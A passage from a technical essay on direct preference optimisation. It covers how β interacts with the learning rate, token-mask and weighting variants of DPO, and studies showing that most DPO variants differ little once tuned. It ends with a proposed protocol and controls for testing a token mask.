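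Trying more values of β at one learning rate isn't enough, because β also scales the update. Kruzhilov (2026), in *Disentangling Optimization Scale from Preference Scale in DPO*, assumes that training on a pair effectively stops once $\beta\,\sigma(-m)$ falls below some tolerance τ. The log-ratio difference at that point is

$$\frac{1}{\beta}\log\left(\frac{\beta}{\tau} - 1\right)$$

With τ = 0.0006, this is 51 for β = 0.1, 275 for β = 0.01 and 424 for β = 0.002. At β = 0.001, the gradient is below the tolerance from the start, so the policy never changes. Five-seed runs of a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model showed this rise and fall. The KL divergence per token reached 0.83 at β = 0.002 and 0.54 at β = 0.01, while the smallest values of β left the policy close to the reference model.

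Kruzhilov used plain gradient descent for those runs. AdamW, the usual optimiser, rescales updates and partly hides the effect, though it reappears at very small β. A fair search must therefore vary β and the learning rate together.

One can also separate the two effects of a mask directly. The loss

$$\mathcal{L} = -\,\mathrm{sg}\big[\sigma(-m_1)\big]\; m_2$$

has the gradient $-\sigma(-m_1)\nabla m_2$, where sg means that the program treats the bracket as a constant. The margin $m_1$ then sets the weight and $m_2$ the direction, and each can include all tokens or only the retained ones:

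| | Direction from all tokens | Direction from retained tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Weight from all tokens | DPO | mask without the change in weight |
| Weight from retained tokens | change in weight only | frequency mask |

If the lower-left run matches the frequency mask, the choice of tokens to push on was not what helped.

### A test with better controls

*GAW-PO* makes a closer comparison. It leaves the preferred response unchanged and gives each rejected token a weight that is lower when its gradient resembles those of preferred responses. At β = 0.1, it averaged 42.0% on 11 tests of maths, reasoning, code and knowledge, against 41.0% for DPO.

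The experiment then tested seven values of β, from 0.2 down to 0.002. DPO scored best near 0.02 and lost almost all its ability at 0.002. The weighted loss scored best at 0.002, reaching 47.8%. That was higher than DPO's score at any β tested, so a poor choice of β for DPO doesn't explain the gain in this sweep.

The weights lie between 0.27 and 0.73, so they also reduce the total push on the rejected response, much as DPO-Shift does. *GAW-PO* tested whether this reduction alone explains the benefit by trying random weights and uniform weights of the same average. Both did worse than the original weights.

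The β sweep used a single learning rate, 10⁻⁵, five times that of the paper's main DPO baseline, so DPO's collapse at small β may be partly due to steps that were too large. The scores are averages over three seeds, but the untrained starting model's score also varies across three runs, so the seeds may affect only how the models sample their answers, not the training.

The same tests also provide an independent check of older weighting methods. TIS-DPO averaged 41.3%, TI-DPO 40.9% and AAO 40.5%. AAO gives less weight to tokens that have a close match in the other response. These runs used the original papers' settings on one model. TIS-DPO had shown large gains in safety, but on these tasks it beat DPO by only 0.3 points.

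### DPO variants under equal tuning

Small gains over DPO need this much scrutiny because changing DPO's settings alone can change the result by more. In *The Shape of the DPO Hyperparameter Landscape*, Mahadik, Golebiowski and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3 models of five sizes on a grid of learning rates and values of β. For the 4B model, the best settings scored 295 Elo points above the worst, which means the best would win about 85% of direct comparisons with the worst. DPO's whole improvement over the SFT model was 176 points, and the worst settings left the model below its starting level.

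Good settings didn't carry over to other data either. For the 8B and 14B models, the best of nine settings on one preference dataset was the worst on UltraFeedback. Borrowing β from another paper can therefore badly weaken a baseline. Mahadik and colleagues also advise extending the range whenever the best setting lies at its edge, as it did in Saini and colleagues' search. They trained each setting with only one seed, so part of the spread may be chance.

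When researchers tune every method, most of the differences between DPO and its variants disappear. *The Differences Between Direct Alignment Algorithms are a Blur* (Gorbatovski, Shaposhnikov et al., 2025) tests at least six values of β and four learning rates for each of eight losses, including IPO, SimPO and ORPO (a loss without a reference model). After tuning, every variant did about as well as DPO or worse. Performance depended most on whether a loss compares the two responses with each other, as DPO does, or scores each one separately.

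Two smaller comparisons support this. *PORT* (2024) tuned each method separately, and DPO solved 58.9% of the GSM8K problems, IPO 56.4% and ORPO 55.4%. In *A Practical Analysis of Human Alignment with \*PO* (2024), DPO, length-normalised DPO and SimPO scored within 0.05 points of each other at their best settings. DPO's score fell more than the other two when the settings were good but not the best, so a comparison with little tuning can make a variant look better than it is.

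Li (2026), in *Do Post-Training Algorithms Actually Differ?*, compared DPO with 19 alternatives, using five seeds each, on a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen 2.5 model and GSM8K. None was significantly better after correction for the number of comparisons, and SimPO was significantly worse. This is weaker evidence than it sounds:

- DPO's own accuracy varied with a standard deviation of 2.3 points. With that spread in both groups, a variant needed a lead of about 6 points to pass the test. ORPO's lead of 4.1 points did not.
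- Li used default settings instead of tuning each method. SimPO ran with β = 0.1, far below the 2 to 2.5 that its developers recommend.
- The data order ignored the seed because of a software fault, and 12 of the 20 methods ended with exactly the same loss on all five seeds.

These four comparisons cover losses that change the score of a whole response, and none includes a token mask. They give a reason to doubt small gains found with little tuning, but no direct evidence about masks.

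### A protocol for testing a mask

The first step is to name the failure the mask should repair and measure it. For gradient entanglement, that means logging the preferred response's log probability with the masked tokens included. For over-optimisation, it means plotting the win rate of several checkpoints against KL divergence. A mask that raises the win rate without changing the measured failure may still be useful, but the proposed explanation for the gain is wrong.

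The comparison needs at least five methods: DPO, the mask, the two mixed versions from the table above, and a mask of random token types that covers the same share of token occurrences as the original mask. The random mask should select whole types instead of single positions, so that shared openings still cancel. Its coverage should match the original mask's separately for preferred and rejected responses, because unequal coverage would favour one side. Several random draws are better than one, since a single draw may include an important type.

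Each method then gets its own search over β and the learning rate, with the same number of trials. The search range widens until the best value no longer lies at its edge. A mask's threshold also needs tuning, so if the mask is tried at three thresholds, DPO should get three times as many combinations of β and learning rate as the mask gets at each threshold. Settings should be chosen by win rate on development prompts rather than by validation loss. Mahadik and colleagues found that the setting with the lowest validation loss scored, on average, closer to the worst setting than to the best on chat tests.

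Short runs can reduce the compute needed. In the same study, the ranking of settings after 30% of training correlated at 0.76 with the final ranking for the 8B model, so one can reasonably stop most runs there and finish only the best three. With 18 settings per method, the search takes the equivalent of 7.5 full runs, and five fresh seeds at the chosen setting bring the total to 12.5. At about 28 H100 GPU-hours per run, as in Yuan and colleagues' 8B experiments, the five methods together need around 1,750 GPU-hours before evaluation.

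Whether five seeds are enough depends on how much the runs vary. Detecting a gain of 2.6 points in 80% of experiments takes about four runs per method if the standard deviation between runs is 1 point, and about 13 if it is 2.3 points, as it was for DPO in Li's study. The seed must change the data order, which one can check by seeing whether the training losses differ.

The final comparison uses test prompts that played no part in the tuning, and it reports response lengths beside length-controlled win rates. The controls then narrow down the cause:

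| Result | Likely explanation |
|---|---|
| Retuned DPO matches the mask | The mask only changed the effective β or step size |
| The random mask with equal coverage does as well | Training on fewer tokens helps, whichever they are |
| The run with only the weight changed does as well | The gain comes from the gradient weight |
| The mask wins, but the preferred response loses as much probability as before | The mask helps for a reason other than reduced displacement |
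| The mask wins, and the preferred response keeps more of its probability at the same KL divergence | Masking these tokens reduces displacement |
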